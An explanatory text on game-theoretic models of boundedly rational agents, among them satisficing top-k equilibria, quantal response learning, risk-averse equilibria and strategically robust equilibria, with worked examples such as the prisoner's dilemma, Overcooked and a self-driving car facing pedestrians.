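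In *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games*, Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2026) call a game acyclic if players who move one at a time to best responses can never return to an earlier outcome. All potential games, which economists use to model traffic, competition between firms and much else, are acyclic. But among random games with a pure Nash equilibrium, the share that are acyclic approaches zero as the number of players or actions grows. Some of the most widely used games in economics are therefore very rare among the random games that the theorems describe.

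This can make the probabilities in the theorems too low or too high. Potential games always have a pure Nash equilibrium, so the figure of 63% is too low for them. Games built on conflict, such as rock-paper-scissors, may have none. A designer can't use a result about nearly all random games to estimate the probability that a particular market or negotiation will have an equilibrium.

### Reaching an equilibrium

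An equilibrium is of limited use if players can't find it. Pradelski and Tarbush study players who wake at random times. A player who wakes looks at the others' current actions and picks one of its top kᵢ responses, each with positive probability. If nothing has changed since the player last woke, it keeps its action.

In the 11–20 game with k = 2, a player who wakes usually either undercuts the other by one or asks for 20. The players might undercut each other for a while, but eventually both ask for 20. One of them may still move to 19, which is also a top-2 response. Play stops permanently once both players have woken at the same equilibrium and kept their actions, because neither then sees a change to react to.

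Pradelski and Tarbush prove that this process reaches a satisficing equilibrium with probability 1 in all but a share of games that shrinks exponentially as the number of players grows. The theorem requires a fixed limit on the number of actions and a k of at least 2 for every player. It doesn't determine which equilibrium the players reach or how long they take.

The proof relies on a result by Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2023) in *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics*. They found that in nearly all games with many players and a pure Nash equilibrium, best-response moves can lead from any outcome that isn't a pure Nash equilibrium to every outcome that is. Pradelski and Tarbush take a satisficing equilibrium with k = 2 and turn it into a pure Nash equilibrium by altering the game slightly, lowering the ranking of the actions that some players would have preferred there. In nearly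 all cases, a path of best responses in the altered game then leads to it, and players with k = 2 or more can follow the same path in the original game.

Hart and Mas-Colell's impossibility result still holds, because it concerns rules that must work in every game. Here, players fail in only a small share of games, except that the share can be large when there are just two players. Johnston and colleagues (2026) note that for two players, the share of games with such paths falls to zero as the number of actions grows. With very many actions, only about 1.3% of three-player games with a pure equilibrium lack such paths, and about 0.002% of four-player games. Two AI agents negotiating in ordinary language have an enormous number of possible actions, so their situation is far from the one the convergence theorem covers.

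Finding an equilibrium by computer can also be difficult. Ahunbay and colleagues studied games whose payoffs are calculated by a compact program, because a full payoff table would be too large with many players. They proved that deciding whether such a game has an outcome in which nobody plays their worst action is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Deciding whether the game has a pure Nash equilibrium is also NP-complete, so letting every player settle for any action but their worst doesn't make the hardest cases easier.

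The problem becomes easier if some players are exempt. When each player has ten actions, a randomized algorithm can quickly find an outcome in which 20% of players choose one of their two best actions. Finding an outcome in which a larger share do so is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every NP-complete problem. Choosing actions at random also achieves 20% on average, since a random action has a 20% chance of being in a player's top two. Ahunbay and colleagues found that avoiding worst actions is much easier than finding a pure Nash equilibrium in some games where players interact only with their neighbors.

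### Testing the theory on behavior

Checking whether past choices fit a given k is much easier than finding an equilibrium. The test uses a record of each player's available actions and choices to check whether some set of preferences would place every choice in the player's top k. For example, suppose a player has the same three actions available on three occasions and picks a different one each time, while the other players do the same thing each time. No fixed ranking can put all three actions in its top two, so k can't be 2.

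Pradelski and Tarbush's algorithm runs this test for each player separately, in time that grows polynomially with the numbers of players, observations and actions. It can also find the smallest k that fits the data. But a good fit doesn't show why a player behaves this way, because a player who considers only a few options and one who stops searching early can produce the same data.

Pradelski and Tarbush know of no data suitable for this test. Researchers could instead pay people for their choices in an experiment so that their preferences are known, but existing data sets of this sort mostly cover games with too few actions. Recent work on the 11–20 game might help. *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (2026) uses 4,172 human choices from 1,480 variants of the game, which differ in the permitted requests, the bonuses and the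 rules for earning them. These data could show whether a single k predicts play across many games, but not how consistently any individual follows a top-k rule, because nearly every participant made just one choice.

### Computer agents with a payoff threshold

A designer can also define "good enough" as a payoff, as Simon did. *Multi-Agent Systems with Quantitative Satisficing Goals* (Rajasekaran, Bansal and Vardi, 2023) studies agents that act over an unlimited number of steps. Each agent wants its total reward, with later rewards counting for less, to reach a fixed threshold, and it gains nothing from exceeding it. An equilibrium is a set of deterministic strategies in which no agent that misses its threshold could reach it by changing only its own strategy.

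They give an example of how such goals can make cooperation possible. The numbers here are chosen to fit that example. A reward's value halves with each step of delay. Agent A can take 10 points immediately or hand control to agent B. If B gets control, it can collect 1 point per step for as long as it likes, or stop and release 1,000 points to A.

If B maximizes its total, it never stops, because another step always adds a little. Its total would approach 1, and A would get nothing. A can foresee this, so it takes the 10 points instead, and B gets 0. If B has a threshold of 0.9, it reaches 0.94 after four steps and has no reason to continue. If it stops there, A's reward is worth about 31 points after discounting, so both agents do better.

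However, B's goal doesn't give it a reason to stop either. Once its total reaches the threshold, B meets its goal equally well if it keeps collecting points forever and leaves A with nothing. The threshold makes the cooperative equilibrium possible, but a designer who wants B to stop has to add an instruction to stop.

Thresholds also make equilibria easier to compute. An automaton is a machine with a finite number of states that reads a sequence one item at a time. Here it reads an agent's rewards and tracks the gap between their running total and the threshold, rescaling the gap at each step to account for discounting. Once the total is too far below the threshold for future rewards to close the gap, or too far above it for future losses to matter, the agent's success or failure is certain. If the discount factor is a whole number, the gap can take only finitely many values before that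 point, so a finite number of states is enough to track it.

To look for an equilibrium, the algorithm works as follows.

1. Choose a set of agents that will reach their thresholds.
2. Combine the agents' automata with a model of the game to describe every course of play in which exactly those agents succeed.
3. For each remaining agent, imagine that all the others join forces to stop it. Remove any course of play that passes through a point where the agent could succeed anyway.
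4. If any course of play is left, an equilibrium exists for the chosen set of agents. Otherwise, try another set.

The agents that reach their thresholds have nothing to gain by deviating, so they need no check in step 3. Rajasekaran and colleagues proved that the memory needed for the whole search grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The search's running time can still grow exponentially.

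The restriction to whole-number discount factors is serious because the smallest factor that discounts at all is 2, which halves the value of a reward at every step. An agent that plans far ahead discounts much less. No automaton of the required type exists for discount factors between whole numbers.

A single threshold is also a crude goal, because an agent treats a near miss and a total failure alike. So Rajasekaran and colleagues let agents have several thresholds, such as 5, 10 and 15, and try to meet as many as possible. The search still needs only polynomial space. If an agent's thresholds cover its whole range of possible totals and neighboring thresholds are at most ε apart, any gain of at least ε takes it past another threshold. An equilibrium among such agents is thus also an ε-equilibrium in their actual rewards. Whether every ε-equilibrium corresponds to one of these threshold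 equilibria is still open.

### What an outsider needs to know

An outsider who wants to work out which outcomes are stable for top-k agents needs to know each agent's k and how it ranks its actions against anything the others might do. For threshold agents, the outsider needs to know their thresholds and how the game determines their rewards. The agents' beliefs about one another don't matter in either case. Pradelski and Tarbush point out that the agents also don't need to know one another's preferences or how rational the others are. If all the agents announced their actions and the result was a satisficing equilibrium, each could confirm from the announcement alone that its own action was good enough.

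This is an advantage when nobody knows how the other agents reason, but it applies only once agents can observe or correctly predict one another's actions. Arad and Rubinstein's students had to choose a request without seeing the other player's. A top-2 agent in their position would have to guess the other player's request before it could rank its own options, so an outsider would still need to know its beliefs.

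An outsider may also need to know how an agent chooses among acceptable actions. Suppose player A moves first in the prisoner's dilemma and B sees the move. If B maximizes its payoff, A's best choice is to defect, and each gets 1. If B accepts any payoff of at least 1, both of its actions are acceptable after A cooperates. A then gets 3 if B cooperates and 0 if B defects.

*Pure or Unstable* (2026) assumes that the second player in such games, when indifferent, does what the first player prefers. It proves that the first player can then do at least as well against a threshold agent as against a maximizer, in almost all games where the first player's best commitment against the maximizer satisfies a stability condition. If B has the same threshold but breaks ties against A, A gets 0 from cooperating and is better off defecting.

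## Learning agents that are noisy and risk-averse

A top-k rule doesn't determine how often an agent takes each of its acceptable actions. Quantal response does, because it gives every action a probability that rises with the action's payoff. The most common version is the logit rule:

P(a) = exp(λu(a)) / Σ exp(λu(b))

Here u(a) is the expected payoff of action a given how the others behave, the sum runs over all the agent's actions b, and λ is the rationality parameter. If an agent has two actions whose payoffs differ by d, it takes the worse one with probability 1/(1 + exp(λd)). At λ = 1, it takes the worse one 27% of the time when the payoffs differ by 1 point and 0.7% of the time when they differ by 5.

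In a quantal response equilibrium, every player follows a noisy decision rule and responds to the others' actual choice probabilities. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced the concept in 1995. The players make mistakes but anticipate one another's mistakes correctly, unlike level-k players, who assume that others reason less than they do.

### A noisy prisoner's dilemma

If the other player cooperates with probability p, defecting pays 1 + p more than cooperating. When both players have the same λ, the equilibrium probability of cooperating therefore solves

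p = 1/(1 + exp(λ(1 + p)))

Repeated substitution solves this for λ = 1. A guess of 0.5 on the right-hand side gives 0.18, putting 0.18 back in gives 0.23, and further rounds barely change the result. The solution is unique at any λ because a change in one player's probability of cooperating changes the other's by less than a quarter as much.

| λ | Chance of cooperating | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
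| 0 | 50% | 2.25 |
| 0.25 | 41% | 2.07 |
| 1 | 23% | 1.63 |
| 3 | 4% | 1.12 |
| 10 | less than 0.01% | 1.00 |

More rational players earn less here, because they cooperate by accident less often. Stimpson and Goodrich saw the same pattern in their resource-sharing game.

### Why learning agents come to rest there

Players don't have to calculate this equilibrium, because it is a resting point of some common learning algorithms. Many of these algorithms give the agent an entropy bonus to keep it exploring. Entropy measures how random a choice is. It equals −Σ P(a) ln P(a), which is 0 if the agent always takes the same action and about 0.69 (ln 2) if it picks between two actions with equal probability.

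Suppose the bonus is the entropy multiplied by 1/λ, and defecting gives a payoff d higher than cooperating. A small increase in p, the probability of cooperating, then lowers the agent's expected payoff by d per unit of probability and raises its bonus by ln((1 − p)/p)/λ per unit. These changes cancel when p = 1/(1 + exp(λd)), which is the logit rule. Agents that each maximize expected payoff plus bonus, given what the others do, are therefore in a quantal response equilibrium.

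Smoothed Q-learning leads to the same place. In the version that Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras (2023), in *Beyond Strict Competition*, study, an agent keeps an estimate Q of each action's payoff and repeatedly moves it part of the way toward the payoff r that the action currently yields:

Q ← (1 − α)Q + αr

The agent then chooses with the logit rule, using its estimates as the payoffs. The estimates stop changing only when they equal the true payoffs against the other agents' current strategies, and every agent is then playing a logit response to the others.

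Hussain and colleagues also show that such an equilibrium is an approximate Nash equilibrium. If all players have the same λ and at most n actions each, no player can gain more than ln(n)/λ by switching strategy. In the prisoner's dilemma at λ = 1, this limit is 0.69 points, and a player would actually gain 0.28 by always defecting.

### When they get there

Hart and Mas-Colell's three-player game, in which each player wants to choose differently from one of the others, shows how noise can help learning agents settle. When two players mix evenly, the entropy bonus pulls the third back to an even mix, which the payoffs alone don't do. In the continuous-time version of Q-learning, the bonus changes each zero on the diagonal of Hart and Mas-Colell's matrix to −1/λ, and small disturbances die out if λ is below 4. Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem still holds, because with slightly different payoffs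 the learners would settle near the Nash equilibrium instead of exactly at it.

A guarantee for every game requires much more noise. *Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-learning Dynamics* (Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras, 2023) proved that Q-learning converges to a unique quantal response equilibrium whenever 1/λ is greater than δ(N − 1). N is the number of players, and δ is the largest change in the payoff from one player's action that another player can cause by switching actions. In the three-player game, δ is 1, so the theorem requires λ to be below 0.5. In the prisoner's dilemma, a partner's switch from cooperation to defection lowers the payoff from defecting from 5 to 1, so δ is 4 and λ must be below 0.25. With λ in that range, the players cooperate more than 41% of the time, which is close to choosing at random.

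*Linear Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient in Games with Entropy Regularization* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) has a similar result for another learning algorithm. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and 1/λ is more than twice the total number of actions, an upper limit on the agents' distance from equilibrium shrinks by a constant factor at every step. In one simulation, three agents have three, four and five actions, so the result requires 1/λ above 24. An agent this noisy is at most about 4% more likely to take its best action than its worst. With little or no entropy bonus, the simulated agents failed to converge.

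In some games, learners need far less noise to settle. Hussain and colleagues proved that any positive amount is enough in a class that includes two-player games where one player's gain is the other's loss. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, smoothed Q-learners settle on playing each move with equal probability instead of cycling. If a game is close to this class but outside it, the learners end up near the equilibrium of the closest game in the class, even if their strategies never stop changing.

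Convergence can also lower payoffs. In simulations of random games with five and seven players, total payoffs generally fell as Hussain and colleagues increased the noise. In a version of the three-player game above, learners that kept cycling earned more in total than those that settled. The prisoner's dilemma is an exception, so a designer can't know whether noise will help or hurt without knowing the game.

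### The difficulty of computing a Nash equilibrium

Making agents less noisy brings their resting points closer to Nash equilibria. Every finite game has at least one Nash equilibrium, but finding one can be very hard. In a two-player game, the equilibrium probabilities are easy to calculate once you know which actions each player uses. But with 20 actions per player, each player could be using any subset of them, which gives about a trillion pairs of subsets to check.

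Cleverer methods exist, but finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard even with two players. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, which can be reached by a chain of simple steps, but the chain may be exponentially long. A fast method for finding Nash equilibria in all games would also solve every other problem in this class quickly. If a computer can't find an equilibrium in a reasonable time, we have little reason to expect learning agents to reach it.

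No-regret learners can reach a coarse correlated equilibrium in any game. In this looser kind of equilibrium, the players' choices may be coordinated, and no player would do better on average by committing to one strategy in advance. But a game can have many such equilibria, and they may involve actions that are worse than some alternative whatever the other players do, so they are a poor basis for predicting what an individual agent will do.

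### How risk aversion enters the payoff

Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi (2024) found in *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion* that equilibria become computable in every finite game if the players are both noisy and risk-averse enough. They assume that each player dislikes variation in its payoff caused by the other players' random choices. They don't extend this aversion to the player's own random choices, because an equilibrium might not exist if they did.

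One way to model risk aversion is to imagine an adversary for each player. The adversary can change the probabilities of the other players' actions, but incurs a penalty that grows with the size of the change. It chooses the change that minimizes the player's expected payoff plus the penalty, and the player values a strategy at that minimum. Raising the risk-aversion parameter, τ, lowers the penalty for a given change. At τ = 0, the adversary can't change anything, so the player uses its ordinary expected payoff. As τ grows, the player comes closer to considering only the worst case.

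For example, suppose the other player in the prisoner's dilemma cooperates half the time. Cooperating then pays 3 or 0 with equal probability. Under a standard measure called entropic risk, its value is

−(1/τ) ln(½exp(−3τ) + ½exp(0))

At τ = 1, the value of cooperating is 0.64, although its average payoff is 1.5. The imagined adversary has cut the partner's probability of cooperating from 50% to about 5%. Defecting yields 5 or 1, and its value falls from 3 to 1.67. The advantage of defecting therefore shrinks from 1.5 to 1.03. If both players apply the logit rule with λ = 1 to these values, each cooperates 27% of the time in equilibrium, compared with 23% without risk aversion. Risk aversion makes cooperation slightly more likely here because much of defecting's appeal is the chance of getting 5.

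Risk aversion alone doesn't make equilibria easy to compute, and it can remove structure that would have helped. Mazumdar and colleagues give an example of a game in which one player's gain is the other's loss. When both players are risk-averse, some changes in one player's strategy benefit both.

### Why the condition doesn't depend on the game

The proof treats the imagined adversaries as real players, so a two-player game becomes a four-player game. Each adversary gains exactly what its player loses through the payoffs and the penalty. Adding a player's loss to its adversary's therefore cancels these terms and leaves only those that depend on noise and risk aversion. In the enlarged game, averaging the play in any coarse correlated equilibrium gives a Nash equilibrium, as it does in games of pure conflict. The original players' strategies in that Nash equilibrium form the risk-averse quantal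 response equilibrium. No-regret learners can find a coarse correlated equilibrium, so they can also find the risk-averse quantal response equilibrium.

The remaining terms have to satisfy one condition. For two players who use the logit rule and a close relative of entropic risk, it is

τ₁τ₂ ≥ λ₁λ₂

If the players are alike, each has to be at least as risk-averse as it is rational. The condition has the same form for entropic risk when the players follow a slightly different noisy rule.

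The size of the payoffs doesn't affect whether the condition holds. Multiplying every payoff by 10 has the same effect as multiplying both λ and τ by 10, so the players make fewer mistakes but are more cautious. With very large payoffs, they are almost perfectly rational and prepare for the worst, so they play close to their security strategies, which are easy to compute.

This theorem improves on the guarantees for Q-learning because it doesn't require a designer to know how strongly the players affect each other. But the designer still has to know the other player's λ and τ, which are part of the condition. If the other player is perfectly rational or indifferent to risk, no finite amount of noise and caution in the designer's own agent will satisfy the condition. With more than two players, each player's noise has to be at least as large as a sum with one term for every other player, so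 the requirement usually becomes stricter as players join.

### The fit to human play

Mazumdar and colleagues compared their equilibrium with average human play in 13 games from earlier experiments. All have two players with two actions each and no pure Nash equilibrium. The following game comes from a 2003 experiment by Goeree, Holt and Palfrey.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 200, 160 | 160, 10 |
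| Down | 370, 200 | 10, 370 |

In the Nash equilibrium, the column player chooses Left 47% of the time, so Up and Down both pay the row player about 179 on average. A noisy player who ignores risk would choose each half the time against this mix. A risk-averse player would favor Up, which never pays less than 160. According to Mazumdar and colleagues, earlier experiments suggest that neither noise nor risk aversion alone explains people's choices in such games, and that models with both predict those choices best.

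In all 13 games, the researchers found parameters that satisfy the condition and reproduce average play to within 1%, so the computable equilibria include realistic behavior. But the fit is weak evidence that people choose this way, because the model has four adjustable parameters and average play in each game consists of only two numbers, one per player. The researchers also chose the parameters separately for each game and did not use those from one game to predict play in another.

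They then tested the method in a simulated 6-by-6 grid with a cliff. Each agent gets 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 2 for falling. An agent has a 90% chance of moving in the direction it chose, but only a 50% chance when the other agent is close by, so meeting near the cliff is dangerous. With one set of parameters, the first agent took a long route away from the cliff, and the second avoided the first so thoroughly that it never reached its goal. With another set, both took riskier routes and reached their goals, and the first waited in a corner for the second to pass. These two runs illustrate what the parameters do but give little evidence of how reliably a designer could choose good ones.

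### Larger environments

The method for the grid works backward from the last step and solves a game at every position. If the agents must learn how the environment behaves, they need samples of every combination of position and joint action. Ten agents with five actions each have about 9.8 million joint actions at each position.

In *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to environments with too many positions to list. Their algorithm estimates payoffs from a fixed number of features, such as distances, so experience in one position also helps in similar ones. They proved a limit on how much any agent could gain by deviating, averaged over all training games. Part of this limit shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of games, and the rest comes from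 approximation errors that more experience doesn't remove. The agents still have to solve a game over all their joint actions at every step, so the method handles many positions better than many agents.

Nash equilibria are an unreliable basis for learning because estimated payoffs are always slightly wrong. Suppose two players each get 1 if both choose the first action, α if both choose the second, and 0 otherwise. A rule that selects the better equilibrium picks the first action when α is 0.99 and the second when it is 1.01. Gonzales and colleagues show that their equilibrium changes only in proportion to the error. However, some settings have more than one such equilibrium, although they treat it as unique. If α is 1, λ is 10 and the players are almost indifferent to risk, both players nearly always choose the first action in one equilibrium and the second in another. Mazumdar and colleagues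 also caution that their condition doesn't by itself guarantee a unique equilibrium.

Gonzales and colleagues tested their agents in a stag hunt on a 9-by-9 grid. A player who hunts stag gets 4 if the other player does too and 0 otherwise, while a player who hunts hare always gets 2. The most risk-averse agents settled on hare and earned a team total of about 20 per game, while the less risk-averse agents settled on stag and earned about 60. When the researchers made a partner sometimes act wrongly, the hare hunters kept a larger share of their original payoff, though a team that kept all of its 20 would still earn less than one that dropped from 60 to 30.

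Overcooked, a game in which two agents prepare soup together, provides better evidence that risk aversion helps. Moderately risk-averse agents did about as well with their training partners as agents that were only noisy, and better than agents trained to find Nash equilibria. When the partner repeated one action 30% of the time, the risk-averse agents kept 60–80% of their payoff, while the noisy agents and the Nash agents kept less than 40%. Paired with Nash agents they had never met, moderately risk-averse agents earned two to three times as much as their partners. With unfamiliar partners, agents that were only noisy did no better than Nash agents, so the improvement seems to come from risk aversion. The framework also includes, as a special case, strategically robust equilibrium, in which players prepare for the worst behavior within a set distance of what they expect.

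### Noisy coordination in a network

Connections between agents can partly make up for noise. In *Learning to Coordinate over Networks with Bounded Rationality*, Wang, Akyol and Vasconcelos (2026) studied agents that each decide whether to attempt a shared task. An agent that attempts it gains 1 − θ for each neighbor that also does and loses θ for each neighbor that doesn't, where θ is the difficulty of the task. An agent that doesn't attempt it gets 0. At each step, one randomly chosen agent observes its neighbors' current actions and chooses its own by logit response.

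When θ is between 0 and 1, everybody making the attempt and nobody making it are both equilibria. Over time, the agents are most likely to be in the equilibrium whose action is safer for an agent when its neighbors are equally likely to make the attempt or not. If θ is below one half, that is the equilibrium in which everybody makes the attempt. Wang and colleagues proved that the probability of this outcome rises with λ and with the number of links in the network.

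They also found a value of λ that is always high enough to reach a given level of reliability, and it is inversely proportional to the number of neighbors each agent has. For 14 agents, a difficulty of 0.3 and a 90% chance that all agents are making the attempt, their formula gives 12.2 if each agent has two neighbors and 1.9 if all are connected. With 1,400 agents and the same number of neighbors each, this value only about doubles.

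Much of this benefit comes from summing payoffs across neighbors. An agent with twice as many neighbors has twice as much at stake, which has the same effect on a logit response as doubling λ. If agents instead received the average payoff across their neighbors, the formula's result would no longer improve with the number of neighbors.

Agents can also coordinate reliably on the worse outcome. At a difficulty of 0.7, every agent would gain 0.3 per neighbor if all of them tried. But they are most likely to end up in the equilibrium where nobody tries, and adding links or raising λ makes this more likely. The most risk-averse agents in the stag hunt had the same problem.

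### What λ can predict

A designer who fixes an agent's λ can sometimes predict its behavior without knowing anything about its partner. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent with λ = 1 cooperates 12% of the time with a partner that always cooperates, 27% with one that always defects, and somewhere in between with any other partner. The range is narrow because defecting is always better, by 1 to 2 points. In Chicken, the range can be wider because the best action depends on the partner. With the payoffs from Crandall's 2014 paper and λ = 10, an agent holds out 83% of the time against a partner that always yields and 4% against one that always holds out.

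An outsider has to estimate λ from behavior, and a single game may not test the model. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma between identical players, every cooperation rate above zero and up to 50% fits some λ. A second game provides a test. If the payoff for exploiting a cooperator drops from 5 to 4, defecting is always better by 1, so agents whose estimated λ was 1 in the first game should cooperate 27% of the time. If they cooperate 40% of the time instead, an analyst can fit a new λ of about 0.4, but the first estimate failed to predict their behavior. Estimates from different games are comparable only if the payoffs are on a common scale.

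The effect of noise also depends on how a designer builds it into the agent. If a program calculates a payoff for each action and then draws one with the logit rule, λ controls how strongly every choice depends on the calculated payoffs, although those payoffs may be wrong. An entropy bonus acts only during training, so it affects which strategy the agent learns but doesn't keep the agent's choices at a particular λ when the agent later meets new partners or payoffs.

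Even with λ fixed at 1, an agent choosing between two actions takes the one worth 10 points less about 45 times in a million choices. Risk aversion changes how the agent values its actions, but the logit rule still gives every action a positive probability. If an action must never happen, the designer has to remove it from the agent's options.

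## A self-driving car that cannot be sure what pedestrians will do

The noisy agents of the last chapter make mistakes even when they predict the others correctly. An agent can also choose perfectly but predict badly, so it has to decide how far to trust its predictions. Lanzetti, Fricker and colleagues (2025), in *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport*, illustrate the problem with a self-driving car approaching a father and daughter who want to cross the road. The car can maintain its speed, decelerate or stop, and the family can wait or cross. Dörfler (2026), in *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport*, a set of slides on the same work, gives these payoffs, with the car's first:

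| | Family waits | Family crosses |
|---|---|---|
| Car maintains speed | 10, −1 | −50, −100 |
| Car decelerates | 9, −1 | −5, −10 |
| Car stops | 0, −1 | 0, 10 |

The game has two pure Nash equilibria. In one, the car maintains its speed and the family waits. In the other, the car stops and the family crosses. It also has a mixed equilibrium, in which the car decelerates 55% of the time and stops the other 45%, and the family crosses 64% of the time.

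### How quickly maintaining speed becomes a bad choice

If the family crosses with probability q, maintaining speed is worth 10 − 60q to the car, decelerating is worth 9 − 14q, and stopping is worth 0.

| Chance that the family crosses | Maintain | Decelerate | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| 5% | 7 | 8.3 | 0 |
| 10% | 4 | 7.6 | 0 |
| 20% | −2 | 6.2 | 0 |
| 50% | −20 | 2 | 0 |
| 70% | −32 | −0.8 | 0 |

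Decelerating scores 1 point lower than maintaining speed if the family waits and 45 points higher if the family crosses, so it is the better choice once the chance of crossing exceeds 1 in 46, or about 2.2%. Stopping is also better than maintaining speed once that chance exceeds 1 in 6. Decelerating is better than stopping until the chance of crossing reaches 9 in 14, or about 64%.

The car's security strategy is to stop, which guarantees it a payoff of 0. The family's is to wait, which guarantees it −1. If both play safe, the car stays stopped and the family stays on the curb. The car would gain 10 by driving on, and the family would gain 11 by crossing, but neither can count on the other to stay put.

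In a more natural outcome, the car decelerates and the family waits. This isn't a Nash equilibrium, because a car that is certain the family will wait gains a point by maintaining its speed. A top-2 rule would allow the car to decelerate, but would also allow it to maintain its speed.

### Preparing for small departures

Lanzetti and colleagues propose a concept that selects this outcome. In a strategically robust equilibrium, each agent chooses the strategy with the highest worst-case payoff, where the worst case covers every way the others could behave within a distance ε of their equilibrium strategies. In symbols, agent i's strategy pᵢ maximizes

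min U(pᵢ, σ) over all σ within ε of the others' equilibrium strategies

where U is the agent's expected payoff. The distance ε is called the radius. The agents have no fixed forecast of one another to start from, because the strategies at the center of these sets are themselves part of the equilibrium.

Suppose the family is expected to wait and the radius is 0.05. The car prepares for a 5% chance that the family crosses, so it decelerates. The family also prepares for the car to depart from its expected behavior. If the car is expected to stop, the worst case for the family is that it maintains its speed with probability ε. Crossing is then worth 10 − 110ε and waiting is worth −1, so the family crosses only if ε is below 0.1. The equilibria change with the radius as follows.

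| Radius for both | Pure equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below 0.022 | Maintain and wait; stop and cross |
| 0.022 to 0.1 | Decelerate and wait; stop and cross |
| 0.1 to 0.64 | Decelerate and wait |
| Above 0.64 | Stop and wait |

Lanzetti and colleagues solved the game numerically and reported similar thresholds of 0.03, 0.11 and 0.66. The mixed equilibrium also disappears at the middle threshold.

A designer can make the car cautious, but gridlock occurs only if the pedestrians are cautious too. If the family's radius is 0, the car stopping and the family crossing remains an equilibrium whatever the car's radius, and it is the only equilibrium if the car's radius is above 0.64. The car then always stops, the family knows this, and anybody who wants to cross can hold the car up.

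### How the distance works

Optimal transport measures the distance between two strategies by the least work needed to turn one into the other. A strategy is like a set of sand piles, one for each action, with the height of each pile showing the action's probability. The work of moving sand is the amount moved times the distance between the two piles. The radius limits the total work allowed.

The effect of a given radius depends on the distances between actions. In the crossing game, any two different actions are a distance of 1 apart, so a radius of 0.1 allows 10% of the probability to move to any other action. A designer could instead set larger distances for some mistakes than for others. Suppose the car's actions are ordered by speed, with stopping 1 unit from decelerating and 2 from maintaining speed. With a radius of 0.1, a car that should stop then has at most a 5% chance of maintaining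 its speed, and the family keeps crossing until the radius reaches 0.2 instead of 0.1.

A common alternative, Kullback–Leibler divergence, puts a strategy infinitely far from the original if it includes an action the original never uses. If the family always waits in equilibrium, a car using this measure would never prepare for them to cross, no matter how large the radius.

At a radius of 0, agents trust one another completely and the definition reduces to Nash equilibrium. At a very large radius, they prepare for anything and play their security strategies. In two-player games where one player's gain is the other's loss, equilibrium and security strategies coincide, so the radius makes no difference. In rock-paper-scissors, players choose each move a third of the time at any radius. When there are several other agents, the worst case also includes coordinated departures from expected behavior,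 such as two pedestrians stepping out together.

Lanzetti and colleagues proved that a strategically robust equilibrium exists at every radius in any game with finitely many players and actions. They also proved that approximating one is in PPAD, so it is no harder than finding a Nash equilibrium. This is surprising because an agent has to consider infinitely many departures to find its best response. The proof uses an imagined adversary, like the one in the last chapter, that incurs a penalty proportional to the distance between the actions it swaps. The agent chooses the size of the penalty along with its strategy, which turns the search for a worst case into a single linear program.

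If actions are continuous, such as a speed or a quantity of goods, a pure equilibrium exists as long as each agent's payoff is concave in its own action, meaning each further increase in the action helps less or hurts more. The agents don't need to randomize, but they are still protected against others who do.

### When caution raises everyone's payoff

Preparing for the worst normally lowers an agent's payoff when the worst doesn't happen. In the crossing game, the car gives up 1 point by decelerating if the family waits as expected. But Lanzetti and colleagues found games in which every player earns more when all of them are cautious, even if nobody departs from equilibrium.

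In one of these games, a worker chooses whether to work or shirk, and an employer chooses whether to inspect.

| | Inspect | Don't inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Shirk | 0, −5 | 10, −10 |
| Work | 5, 0 | 5, 5 |

In the only Nash equilibrium, the worker shirks half the time and the employer inspects half the time, giving the worker an average of 5 and the employer −2.5. With a radius of 0.25, the worker prepares for an inspection rate 25 percentage points higher than expected, so an actual rate of 25% is enough to make shirking unattractive. The employer similarly prepares for more shirking than there is. Both rates fall to 25%, which raises the worker's average to 5.6 and the employer's to 0.6. Above a radius of 0.5, the worker always works and the employer always inspects, so the worker gets 5 and the employer gets 0.

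In another game, two players each decide whether to contribute 0.4 toward something that is worth 1 to each of them and needs only one contributor. In the mixed Nash equilibrium, each player contributes 60% of the time and gets 0.6 on average. A radius of 0.2 raises the contribution rate to 80% and the average payoff to 0.64. The game also has two pure Nash equilibria, in which one player contributes and gets 0.6 while the other gets 1. Robustness improves on the mixed equilibrium but not on the pure ones, so its benefit depends on which equilibrium the players would otherwise reach.

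When firms compete, the improvement may come at their customers' expense. Suppose two firms choose how much to produce, and the profit on each unit is 12 minus their total output. In the Nash equilibrium, each firm makes 4 units and earns 16. Lanzetti and colleagues show that preparing for a rival to overproduce has the same effect as a higher production cost. With a radius of 3, each firm makes 3 units and earns 18, the most that two identical firms could earn by colluding. At a radius of 6, each earns 16 again, and beyond that each earns less. The firms gain when they produce less because this raises the price their customers pay.

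*Strategically Robust Aggregative Games* (Feik, Lanzetti and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to large groups, where an agent prepares for changes in the group's total behavior instead of each member's. The paper simulated 100 electric cars that each needed 9 kilowatt-hours by morning. Without robustness, the cars concentrated their charging in the hours when other demand was low. With a moderate radius, they spread it out more, and both average and worst-case costs were lower when demand unexpectedly jumped for two hours. But at a radius of 4, they charged almost evenly through the night and no longer took advantage of the low-demand hours. In a version with simpler prices and no other demand, a radius of 1.2 minimized the total cost, even without unexpected demand.

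Velasevic, Lanzetti and Mazumdar (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Control*, studied agents that steer a shared system over time, such as vehicles driving in a convoy. In one example, two controllers are meant to reduce an error to zero, but under their Nash strategies the error shrinks by only about 2% per step, and a small change in either strategy could stop it from shrinking at all. Velasevic and colleagues proved that in several such settings, agents that are robust enough have a unique equilibrium that a computer can find efficiently. In some of their simulations, robustness also improved performance when no agent departed from equilibrium.

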